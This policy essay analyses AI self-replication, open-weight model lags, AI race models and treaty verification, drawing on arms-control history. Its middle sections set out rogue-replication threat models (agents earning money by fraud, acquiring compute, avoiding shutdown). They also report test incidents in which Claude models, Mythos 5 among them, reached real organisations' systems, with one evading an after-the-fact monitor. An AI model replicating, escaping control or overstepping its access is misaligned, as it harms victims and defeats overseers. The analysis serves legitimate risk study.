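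The number of possible targets could grow as smaller models improve. In October 2026 Anthropic tested whether small models could spread across cheap consumer devices such as Android TV boxes. It did not demonstrate a fully autonomous AI worm, but it warned that small models may soon be able to copy themselves this way, according to Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026). Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the threat less novel than it seems. Ordinary malware already spreads this way. In 2016 the Mirai worm took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and similar devices, and most of their owners never noticed. A model small enough for a TV box would be much less capable than the best ones, so even many copies would not necessarily be very dangerous.

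### What might cap the growth

Copies of an AI system cannot keep doubling forever, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found no decisive barrier to their spread. Its 2024 analysis examined "rogue replication", in which AI agents earn money, acquire computing power and avoid shutdown. METR calculated that agents with 5% of the market for one kind of email fraud would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It also thought the authorities would probably be unable to shut down a well-hidden network of small clusters. Even so, METR prioritised measuring models' general autonomy over a specific test threshold for this threat, according to PulseAugur's summary, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*.

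According to Air and colleagues, a chip that can run one of the smaller Qwen models currently rents for $1 to $2 an hour. Running 32,768 copies would cost between $0.8 million and $1.6 million a day, or roughly $290 million to $570 million a year. A fraud business on the scale METR describes could pay for that, but it would need to get tens of thousands of victims' payments past the banks, and cloud companies could ask who was renting so many chips. The agents' operation would therefore become easier to find as it grew. The agents could avoid the rental bill by stealing computing power, but the owners might notice that their expensive chips were busy.

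Defenders can look for large file transfers and unusual chip use, though ordinary AI companies produce plenty of both. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, predicts that some early attempts to gain power will leave obvious traces, but that more capable agents will leave fewer. It also notes that an agent can become more capable as it gains computing power, which would help it obtain still more. In the growth model, r would then rise instead of levelling off as the copies spread.

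The most capable models are harder to hide because they need many chips working together. The Qwen model in the main tests was about 119 gigabytes. If a leading model's weights were 5 terabytes, copying them at the same speed could take most of a day, and few stolen servers could run the model. Self-copying is therefore easiest for models that are some way behind the frontier. A cap of several thousand copies would limit the harm if the copies committed fraud, but it would not be enough protection if a single copy could help somebody make a pandemic pathogen.

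Copies could also spread inside an AI company, where computing power is plentiful. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) covers the best internal models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and concludes that their agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments there. Removal is also easiest inside these companies, because they control the hardware and can halt a model centrally, as OpenAI has arranged to do, but they don't have that control once a copy runs on someone else's machine.

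If copies had already spread around the world, governments would have very few ways to remove them all. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines three: electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI built to fight the rogue system. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), none would be reliable and all could cause enormous collateral damage. A government that would have to destroy its own power grid to remove the last copies would probably wait for very strong evidence, and the copies would keep spreading while it waited.

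Officials may also hesitate because they don't know who is behind an attack. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They needed to attribute the attack before they could settle on an international response. If the number of copies doubled every two days, a week spent on attribution would leave about 11 times as many to remove.

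### Models that reached real systems during tests

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents that show how long an AI system's unauthorised activity can go unnoticed, though none involved self-copying. Its Claude models were taking cybersecurity tests that required breaking into fictional targets. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and they gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

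Anthropic began looking for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and found three incidents the next day. The earliest had happened in April, about three months before. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident from January, which staff had found in August, about seven months after it happened. They then scanned about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as serious.

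A system that doubled monthly would have grown to eight copies if it had gone unnoticed for three months, and to 128 after seven. One that doubled every two days would have run out of suitable machines long before three months. But more copies would also have given more victims the chance to notice, so a system that spreads would probably be detected sooner than these delays suggest.

The fastest response in the four cases was automatic, but it came after the harm had begun. The model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and the repository's security systems removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run the package, and the model had used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.

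Anthropic's investigators could search the records because the models were running on the company's own servers. If a model had copied itself onto a stolen server, those records would not have shown its later activity. Each incident involved a single instance of Claude, and Anthropic found no sign that it tried to conceal evidence or pursue goals beyond the assigned task. The incidents are therefore little evidence that models want to escape, but they do suggest that victims may not notice an AI intruder, even one that makes no effort to hide.

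In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. In its September assessment, it withdrew much of that explanation. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, but when investigators replayed the incident with clearer signs that the target was real, its behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. In Anthropic's tests of its monitoring, new monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour, but a monitor that reviews records afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it judged from the model's written reasoning that nothing was real.

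According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in another incident, during AISI's own testing. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Cutting off the internet during tests would prevent both kinds of accident but make the tests less realistic.

### Open weights cannot be recalled

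People willingly copy open-weights models, so these models don't need to copy themselves. Nobody can recall the copies, so the removal rate d is close to zero and the copies accumulate even if people share them slowly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that users can strip out a model's safeguards and run it where nobody monitors them. A developer that publishes a model's weights also permanently gives up the ability to ban abusive users or improve the safeguards.

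A rule against publishing dangerous models can therefore work only before release. Regulators could require tests first and forbid publication of any model that fails them. For models that could cause a catastrophe, the tolerance threshold is zero releases, even if the rule binds only a few developers.

Most open models are not in that category. Hospitals and companies can run them without sending data to anyone, users can adapt them, and researchers can study their weights. A ban on all open models would prevent the dangerous release, but it would also block all the useful ones.

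### How much time defenders have

The best open models trail the best closed ones, so defenders can see a dangerous capability in a closed model before anyone can download a model that has it. In the newest measurement, from 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days before that date. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. The 64-day figure better reflects the time defenders had, because the lag grows every day until the next open model appears.

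| Source | What it measured | Date of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | December 2026 | 93 days (64 at release) |
| Epoch AI | Cyber ability | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Cyber ability | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | May 2026 | 4 months on average |

Both Epoch AI estimates come from *Open-weight models*, a collection of its findings. Several things could explain the differences. AISI suggested in its 2025 trends report that developers who are behind may train harder for well-known benchmarks, which would make their models look closer to the frontier than they are. Open models may also struggle more with long tasks. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the opposite pattern in an open model called GLM-5.2, which lagged less in cyber ability than in general ability. It matched a closed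 model from February 2026 in cyber ability and one from December 2025 in general ability.

AISI's estimate had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the time available for cyber defence has probably shrunk. Models with equal scores can also differ in reliability. Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same family, completed a simulated attack on a company network in 1 of 10 attempts, according to NIST (2026), while the best closed models succeeded in 6 or 7. Even with a 1 in 10 success rate, an attacker who could try ten times without alerting anyone would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

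One response is to use the lag before open models catch up with closed ones. When a closed model shows a new ability to attack software, companies with access to it can find and fix the weaknesses in that time. Suppose half of all servers are vulnerable at first and their owners halve that share each month. About 12% would still be vulnerable after 64 days, and 0.8% after six months. Either delay would be enough to stop a self-copying attack with an R of 5, which can spread only if more than 20% of servers are vulnerable. With an R of 50, the threshold is 2%, so only the longer delay would be enough. The vulnerable share would also have to fall this far in every cluster of servers, including those run by organisations with no security staff.

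Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, argues that open models help with this defence. His company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, and he says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, who opposes releasing dangerous capabilities, replies that attackers adapt faster. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he says a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both may be right about different victims, since a technology company can install a fix within days while a hospital may depend on equipment its manufacturer rarely updates.

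Publishing a fix can help attackers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. In such cases, faster updates would help more than a longer lag between models.

Unlike a ban on release, adaptation works against stolen models and foreign developers as well as developers who obey the law, and it remains useful if the feared model never appears. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues more broadly for putting resilience at the centre of national AI strategy. But adaptation is a weak argument against restricting release when the defence takes much longer than the lag. Software companies can write and ship a fix in days or weeks, but stockpiling protective equipment, improving ventilation and building factories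 for new vaccines take years. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of comparable American models, and users can remove GLM-5.2's safeguards. If an open model could give substantial help with a pandemic pathogen, a warning of two to seven months would be too short for most of those preparations.

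## How quickly a hidden project could gain a decisive lead

A government that trained a model in secret would keep the model's abilities to itself and could use them to get further ahead, whereas publishing a model's weights gives its abilities to everyone. Whether other states can tolerate a secret project depends on how soon its lead could become decisive.

To gain a decisive strategic advantage, a project must have the best model and be able to turn it into power over every rival before they catch up. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. People who worry about hidden AI projects expect a lead in AI to grow much faster than a lead in nuclear weapons, because AI can help design better AI.

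### How a small lead could grow

Better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a given model roughly threefold a year, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). At that pace, a developer six months ahead has a lead equivalent to about 1.7 times its rival's compute. If it then automates its research and progresses ten times faster, it will make five years of ordinary progress in the six months before its rival also automates. Its lead will still be six months, but that lead will be equivalent to about 243 times its rival's compute.

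A rival one week behind would trail by a factor of only about 1.2. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, says in 80,000 Hours' July 2026 interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that a six-month lead would not let anyone take over the world at an ordinary pace of research, but could do so in an intelligence explosion, when AI that improves AI makes very rapid progress. He also says that two companies that were almost level might stay level throughout.

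The case for expecting such an explosion depends on how fast the number of AI systems doing research could grow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the compute available for running models grows 2.5-fold a year, while each unit of it can do ten times as much work as the year before. Companies can therefore run about 25 times as many AI systems of a given ability each year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. If AI systems contributed as much as human researchers at the start of a year, they could contribute 25 times as much by the end of it. Discoveries would not necessarily come 25 times faster, because researchers also need chips and time for experiments.

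### How much AI speeds up AI research now

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, describes the evidence as mixed. It notes that researchers have to manage ambiguous goals and can take a long time to learn whether a new algorithm has improved a model. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that, in the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Their estimate rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

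Kokotajlo expects more, with a median forecast that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. He relies partly on METR's finding that the length of coding task an AI can complete alone has grown exponentially for years, although models are now too capable for METR's test to measure the trend well. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also cites September 2026 papers in which OpenAI and Anthropic began reporting on the pace of their own research.

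Faster coding speeds up research by a smaller factor, because coding is only part of the work. If AI made coding ten times faster, and coding took 40% of researchers' time, research would go about 1.6 times faster. If AI did the same for 90% of the work, research would go about five times faster. The speed-up could therefore stay modest for years and then rise quickly as AI took over the remaining tasks. Governments that waited for a large speed-up before negotiating might have little time left.

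### A model of the race

In a race that one developer can win outright, the others have a reason to take risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with n teams, each trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

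A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning is worth se more than letting a rival win. But the cut also adds risk in the one race in n that the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

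s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

If every team knows every team's capability, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. To overtake, the second team would need a safety level of s − Δ, where s is now the leader's safety level. Overtaking is not worthwhile if s − Δ is less than s(1 − e), the value of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as Δ ÷ e, again capped at 1, without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

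The table shows the chance of disaster that the model's formulas give when μ is 2.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity make disaster more likely here. More knowledge of where the teams stand also makes it more likely, which surprised the researchers. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions, whereas a team that doesn't know where it stands has more reason to keep them, because it might win without cutting them.

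Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to take more precautions than the race would otherwise allow, but they do not model a team that breaks the agreement. To add one, suppose two equally capable teams with an enmity of 1 agree on complete safety. Each has an even chance of winning, so the agreement is worth 0.5 to each. If one team secretly lowers its safety to 0.95, it is certain to win the race and has a 95% chance of success, which nearly doubles its expected payoff.

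A team that starts behind by Δ can win only by lowering its safety to just under 1 − Δ. If it complies, it gets 1 − e, so cheating pays when Δ is smaller than e. With an enmity of 0.5, a team 0.3 behind would cheat, but a team 0.7 behind would not. The agreement could therefore survive without enforcement if every potential cheater were far enough behind, but the necessary gap grows with enmity. States that expect the winner to dominate them permanently would have an enmity close to 1.

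The honest side also needs to know how large the gap is. If it suspects a hidden project but can't tell how advanced the project is, it may cut its precautions to beat a rival that is years behind or does not exist. Openness could then reduce the danger, contrary to the model's result. It could also let other states stop a violator, which no team in the model can do.

### Plan A's case for tolerance

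The AI Futures Project designed Plan A so that a hidden project would be far behind. The plan assumes that both governments may cheat. In one branch of the scenario, China hides about 500,000 H100-equivalents beneath a hydroelectric power station. Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought somewhat more than that into China by the end of 2025. The hidden stock is 0.25% of the scenario's world total of 200 million, or 0.5% of the half used for AI research.

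The project's forecasters calculate that a covert effort on this scale would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence. A reader who worked through the scenario put the date at about 2044, some 14 years after the pause began. The reader found this baffling because, without the deal, the leading companies would have got there around 2031, one year after the pause began. A co-author replied that compute is a key driver of progress, and the hidden project has very little.

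A rule of thumb gives a rough check on that answer. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from July 2026 by the researcher Tom Davidson, cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Suppose the leading company would have used 20 million chips for research, 40 times as many as the hidden project. The rule then makes the company

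5^(log₁₀ 40) ≈ 13 times faster

and the hidden project needs about 13 years. This is close to the reader's 14, though the 20 million is only an illustration, and the project's own model is far more detailed. If the company used all 100 million research chips, the answer would be about 41 years.

Kokotajlo has a more general argument for tolerating small hidden projects. Anyone who thinks 100,000 hidden chips could produce superintelligence in two years should also expect today's largest data centres to do it within months. On that view, the current race is more alarming than any cheating under a treaty. But if progress depends heavily on compute, hidden projects are slow and a treaty is easier to enforce.

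This is a good reason to prefer a treaty to an open race, but it doesn't guarantee that the treaty will hold. The monitored companies could stay ahead of the hidden project only if they kept developing AI. Plan A therefore lets them advance at a controlled pace, which Kokotajlo would adjust to keep them ahead of any covert effort. He also accepts that a small project could do "all sorts of things" over several decades. Astral Codex Ten treats the estimate of a decade as one of the deadlines for the two governments to achieve what they want from the deal.

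### Leaks and the starting date

The 13-year figure assumes that the hidden project does all its own research. Under Plan A, companies must publish their algorithms, so a covert team could read almost everything those companies discovered.

One unit is the work that the leading company would have finished in a year. On its own, the hidden project completes about 0.076 units a year. If the monitored companies publish algorithms worth 0.05 units a year, and the hidden project can use all of them, it finishes one unit in about eight years. If they publish 0.1 units a year, it finishes in about six. The estimate of more than a decade therefore holds only if the monitored companies make very slow progress in algorithms or the hidden project can't use much of what they publish. Plan A restricts new algorithms partly for this reason.

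Several readers of the plan doubt that regulators could slow algorithmic progress that much. One imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a new training method, which rivals copy while an overworked American agency is still asking questions. He thinks governments could slow progress by a factor of two at most. If so, the monitored companies would complete half a unit a year and reach superintelligence in two years, so the deal would fail even without a hidden project. Another participant in the discussion quotes someone who helped write the plan as agreeing that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation, because openness alone would not do enough to reduce companies' incentive to innovate.

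How long the hidden project would need depends as much on when the deal starts as on the leaks. In Kokotajlo's typical case, the deal begins when the leading companies are about a year from superintelligence, and the hidden project would need 13 years. If the companies were only a month away, it would need 13 months, and if they were three years away, about 40 years. These figures assume that the hidden project starts from the same level of AI as the leaders. A project that had not stolen their latest model would need longer, unless the deal let China catch up before the pause, as China might insist.

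### Davidson's objection

Davidson worries most about a breach by one of the monitored parties. Plan A slows algorithmic progress but lets data centres grow, so each year the parties own more compute that they could use if the deal collapsed. He compares this growing stock of compute to dry tinder piling up inside a city that is trying to keep out a fire.

By the start of 2033, three years into the deal, the world has about 100 times as much compute as when the deal began. By 2040 it has about 10,000 times as much. Under the five-for-ten rule, each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion five times faster. A 100-fold increase therefore makes it 25 times faster, so a process that would have taken a year takes about two weeks. A 10,000-fold increase makes it 625 times faster, so the same process takes 14 hours.

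A single violator would have only its own share of the world's compute, but this makes little difference. According to Forethought, the American share would fall from about 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040. America's own stock would still have grown about 4,400-fold, which shortens the year to roughly 25 hours. The shortest figures may also be too short because more chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but some experiments can't start until others have finished. Nobody has tested the rule over a 10,000-fold range.

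The rule also links Davidson's objection to the case for tolerating hidden projects. The table shows how long one year of work would take under different assumptions about the value of compute.

| Speed-up from ten times the compute | Hidden project with 1/40 of the leader's compute | Monitored violator after a 100-fold rise | Monitored violator after a 10,000-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 years | 3 months | 3 weeks |
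| 3 times | 6 years | 6 weeks | 4.5 days |
| 5 times | 13 years | 2 weeks | 14 hours |
| 10 times | 40 years | 4 days | under an hour |

If compute matters a lot, governments can tolerate hidden projects for decades, but a monitored violator could finish before anyone decided what to do. Governments would have more time to respond to a monitored violator if compute matters little, but hidden projects would become dangerous within a few years. A supporter of Plan A therefore can't assume both that hidden projects are tolerable for decades and that governments would have this extra time to respond.

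The number of parties able to move this fast would also grow as more companies and countries acquired enough compute. If each had a 1% chance of breaking out in a given year, the yearly risk would be 2% with two parties and 18% with 20. Davidson adds that each party would have a reason to break out first if it suspected another of preparing to. A violator could move even faster by using all the published algorithms that regulators had banned.

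How much worse this makes the world depends on what would have happened without the deal. Davidson accepts that if an ordinary race were 99% likely to end in human extinction, making the final stage 100 times faster could add very little risk. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion, and the chance of extinction was 10%, the extra compute could create a new danger.

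Kokotajlo shares the worry about speed and offers two safeguards. First, companies would publish their research logs in real time, so that rivals and the public could spot a dangerous project at once. With monthly audits, a two-week process could start and finish between visits. Second, each side could destroy the other's new data centres if it was willing to. He concedes that governments might hesitate, particularly if a violator offered plausible evidence that its AI was safe.

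Even with perfect logs, governments would not think faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the problem with a twentieth century that runs at ten times its real speed. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to respond to Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that if the decision had been made within 24 hours, it would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

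### Limiting hardware instead

Davidson proposes reversing Plan A. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. If the deal then collapsed, nobody would have a large stock of unused compute, and violators would have to spend years building one. He also argues that this choice is easier to undo, because a government can loosen limits on hardware later more easily than it can dismantle a huge industry.

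The drawback is that algorithms leak more easily than chips. Under Plan A, the number of hidden chips stays at 500,000, but if leaked algorithms made them three times as useful every year, after five years they could do as much as about 120 million could at the start. Even at half that pace of improvement, they would match nearly 8 million. Forethought suggests better security, algorithms that work only at large scale, and software designed to run badly on any hardware except the approved kind. Each would slow the leak, but someone would have to maintain these measures for as long as the hidden chips kept working.

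Kokotajlo calls the proposal very reasonable and says he would be happy with it, but he prefers his own version for reasons that go beyond leaks. Governments can destroy a data centre but can't uninvent an algorithm. Plentiful compute also lets developers choose safer methods that need more of it. For example, today's models reason partly in readable text, but future ones may use internal numbers that people can't follow. If the readable method needed ten times the compute, Plan A's companies could have enough within a year or two, but companies with a fixed number of chips would have to run their models ten times slower.

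Davidson is unsure which version is safer and only leans towards limiting hardware first. The answer depends partly on whether hidden projects or open breaches are the more likely failure. Limiting hardware protects better than limiting algorithms against a monitored party that breaks out, but worse against a secret one.

### If the other chips are dismantled

Some readers of Plan A would go further and destroy most AI chips, along with the factories and machines that make them. This would make a hidden project more powerful relative to the rest of the world. If someone hides 100,000 chips in a world that has 200 million, they have 0.05% of the total. If the rest of the world keeps two million, the hidden share is almost 5%. If it keeps none, whoever hid the 100,000 chips has the most powerful AI project on Earth, much as a country that hid a few warheads would have the most powerful arsenal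 in a world that had abolished nuclear weapons.

The 100,000 chips would support no more research than before. They might even support less, because the project would have fewer published algorithms to copy. But nobody else would be able to stay ahead or defend against whatever the project built. Cutting everyone else's compute therefore makes a hidden project more dangerous without slowing it much, unless the search for chips also finds the hidden ones.

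After the AI Futures Project published Plan A, one of its members described in a discussion how dismantling the chip industry might go wrong. In his scenario, by 2040 people have learned to live without advanced computing, and talks on restarting AI development drag on. Meanwhile, a covert team has improved its algorithms tenfold or a hundredfold since 2030 and is a few years from automating its own research. Superintelligence could follow a few years after that. He still said that dismantling the industry might be as good as Plan A or better.

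The reader who had proposed dismantling the chip industry expected that spies would have a better than 70% chance of discovering a hidden project. He thought two governments frightened enough to destroy their own chip factories would be unlikely to start one, and that if the deal collapsed, rebuilding the industry and training advanced models again would take 10 to 20 years. Another participant doubted that fear would deter them, arguing that each government could still gain power by building something slightly more capable than the treaty allowed, and that more frightened governments would agree on a lower limit and then be tempted to exceed that. Rebuilding may be easier for some countries than for others. The same discussion cites a Reuters report that a Chinese team completed a prototype of the most advanced kind of chipmaking machine in 2025, although it had not yet produced a working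 chip.

### From superintelligence to dominance

These estimates all measure the time until a hidden project has superintelligence. Sceptics point out that the project would then need time to put it to use. An AI could design a new weapon in a day, but someone would still have to obtain materials, build the factory and fix any problems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science more than fields such as drug development, which depend on slow or expensive experiments.

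One participant in the Plan A discussion who has worked in industry thinks forecasters routinely underestimate this stage. Folding sheet metal, a basic factory task, is extremely hard for a robot to learn. He expects factories that build more factories to take years to set up, even on very optimistic assumptions, because of permits, raw materials and transport. Construction on that scale is also hard to hide. The reader who favoured dismantling the chip industry argued that a covert project would have to build robots, then better robots, then more chips and drones, and that other states would notice and bomb it.

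This would give other states more time to respond, possibly several more years. It would help less if the AI could do decisive harm without factories. Davidson suggests that a violator might disrupt an enemy's military operations, and a cyberattack that did this would need only computers. A superintelligent system that escaped its owner's control could also be dangerous, even if the owner never gained an advantage from it.

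The delay also depends on how many machines the AI could take over. A hidden project that started with 1,000 robots and doubled their number every six months would need five years to reach a million. Plan A's scenario has billions of robots by the late 2030s. An AI that gained control of 1% of one billion robots would have ten million immediately, so physical delays offer the least protection in the highly automated economy that Plan A would create.

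## What happens after a violation is found

Detecting a violation before it does harm helps other states only if they are willing to respond. The American strategist Fred Iklé made this point when governments were debating how to detect secret nuclear tests. Iklé's *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) argues that the risk of detection won't deter a state unless it fears the consequences will outweigh its gains. He returned to the problem in "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961.

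*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) reports that Iklé expected political and economic sanctions to work better on cautious states than on adventurous ones. He also thought governments would struggle to sustain sanctions, because the world soon forgets a violation and the injured country may care more about its long-term plans than about punishing a past breach.

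Iklé divided military responses into two kinds. In a restorative response, the injured country builds whatever it would have built without the treaty. This is a poor deterrent, because a cheat that is caught only returns to the original balance. Even if inspectors have a 99% chance of catching it, the cheat risks nothing and has a 1% chance of getting ahead. Iklé described the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A punitive response leaves the cheat worse off than if it had complied, but the injured country has to spend more on defence and risk an arms race.

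Good detection can't make up for a weak response. Suppose inspectors catch 90% of violations and other states punish 30% of those. The violator then has a 27% chance of punishment and keeps its gain the rest of the time, so only a penalty above 2.7 times the gain will deter it. Perfect detection would lower the required penalty only to 2.3 times the gain. Doubling the chance of a response to 60%, with detection still at 90%, would lower it to 0.85 times.

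Roberts adds two reasons why states may not respond. Many members of a large treaty have little to fear from a particular violator. Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, for example, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's. The accuser also has to convince the other members. In the 1980s the Reagan administration failed to persuade allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Asia, and many allies concluded that they couldn't trust American evidence. Roberts notes that some governments may also find it easier to argue about evidence than to act on it.

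Ifft divides verification into three questions: whether anyone can detect illegal activity, who decides that it is illegal, and what the response should be. He considers the first largely technical and the other two largely political. Responding to the first signs of a violation therefore takes as long as it takes to confirm the violation, choose a response and carry it out.

### Russia's banned missile

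When Russia broke the INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, confirming the violation and deciding how to respond took about ten years. The dates in the table come from the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

| Stage | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming | First signs, 2008 | Public US finding, July 2014 | About 6 years |
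| Deciding | July 2014 | Trump announces withdrawal, October 2018 | About 4 years |
| Acting | October 2018 | The treaty ends, 2 August 2019 | About 9 months |

*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a November 2018 US briefing, explains how Russia disguised its tests of the 9M729 missile. The treaty allowed a state to test a missile over banned distances from a fixed launcher if it intended to base the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test could pass as legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a banned range.

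The United States first raised the matter with Russia in 2013. Coats says that Russia denied everything, made counter-accusations and asked for more details to learn how the Americans had found out. Russia did not acknowledge that the missile existed until Washington published its name in late 2017, and then maintained that its range was legal. In 2018 a deputy foreign minister said that the missile had flown less than 480 kilometres at its maximum range. America's NATO allies saw the evidence and sided with Washington.

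Russia continued its programme throughout the dispute. It had completed its flight tests by 2015, apparently deployed the missile in December 2016, and had several battalions in the field by late 2018. The United States called two meetings of the treaty's compliance commission, reviewed its options for most of 2017, and then announced diplomatic, economic and military measures, but none of these steps changed Russia's behaviour.

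Witnesses at the House Armed Services Committee hearing *INF Withdrawal and the Future of Arms Control* (2019) disagreed about how to respond to Russian violations of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Paula DeSutter, a former head of verification at the State Department, blamed the Obama administration for not confronting Russia between 2010 and 2013. She said that in earlier disputes Moscow had never admitted a violation but had often quietly corrected it, so a refusal to correct one suggested that it was deliberate. An early complaint can therefore help to confirm a violation as well as stop it. Former senator Richard Lugar thought that Russian violations were easier to expose and reverse if the United States stayed in the treaty. Alexander Vershbow, a former deputy head of NATO, considered withdrawal legally justified but feared that it would help President Putin by freeing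 Russia to deploy more missiles.

The withdrawal was a restorative response in Iklé's sense. It restored the United States' right to build such missiles but did not remove any of Russia's, and NATO said it had no intention of putting new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe. The United States could withstand the delay, partly because it had other weapons. Vershbow thought existing American programmes could offset the military advantage Russia hoped to gain.

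An equally slow response to an AI violation would take about 11 years from the first signs. That is nearly as long as the 13 years a small hidden project might need under Plan A, and far longer than the two weeks a monitored violator might need three years into the deal.

### The CFC-11 emissions

Another treaty, the Montreal Protocol, survived a large violation that lasted for years. It required countries to stop producing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone layer, by 2010. One CFC, CFC-11, had been common in insulating foam. Old foam would continue to leak it, but total emissions should have fallen steadily.

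In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Montzka, Dutton and colleagues estimated that CFC-11 emissions averaged 54,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 tonnes a year from 2014 to 2016. Average annual emissions rose by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, while governments were reporting almost no production.

The researchers had to rule out innocent explanations for why CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling only half as fast as before. The slowdown could have meant higher emissions or a change in how air circulates. But the difference in CFC-11 levels between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by 50%, and a change in circulation alone did not produce this in their simulations. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 levels had begun to rise and fall with those of other industrial gases from eastern Asia. Leaks from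 old foam could explain the figures only if the rate of leakage had doubled over 15 years, which they thought unlikely. They concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again, though circulation might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions.

They submitted the paper in November 2017 and *Nature* published it in May 2018, about five years after the emissions began to rise. China inspected factories later that year and in 2019. The inspectors found far less illegal production than the atmospheric measurements implied, but emissions fell anyway. According to *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), global emissions were about 70,000 tonnes in 2018 and fell by 18,000 tonnes in 2019, returning to their level before 2013. Eastern China accounted for about 60% of both the rise and the fall, with wide margins of error.

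Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the unexpected emissions totaled between 120,000 and 440,000 tonnes by 2019. Every million tonnes delays the global recovery of the ozone layer by about three years, so the violation delayed it by 0.4 to 1.3 years. The delay for the Antarctic ozone hole is 0.5 to 3.1 years.

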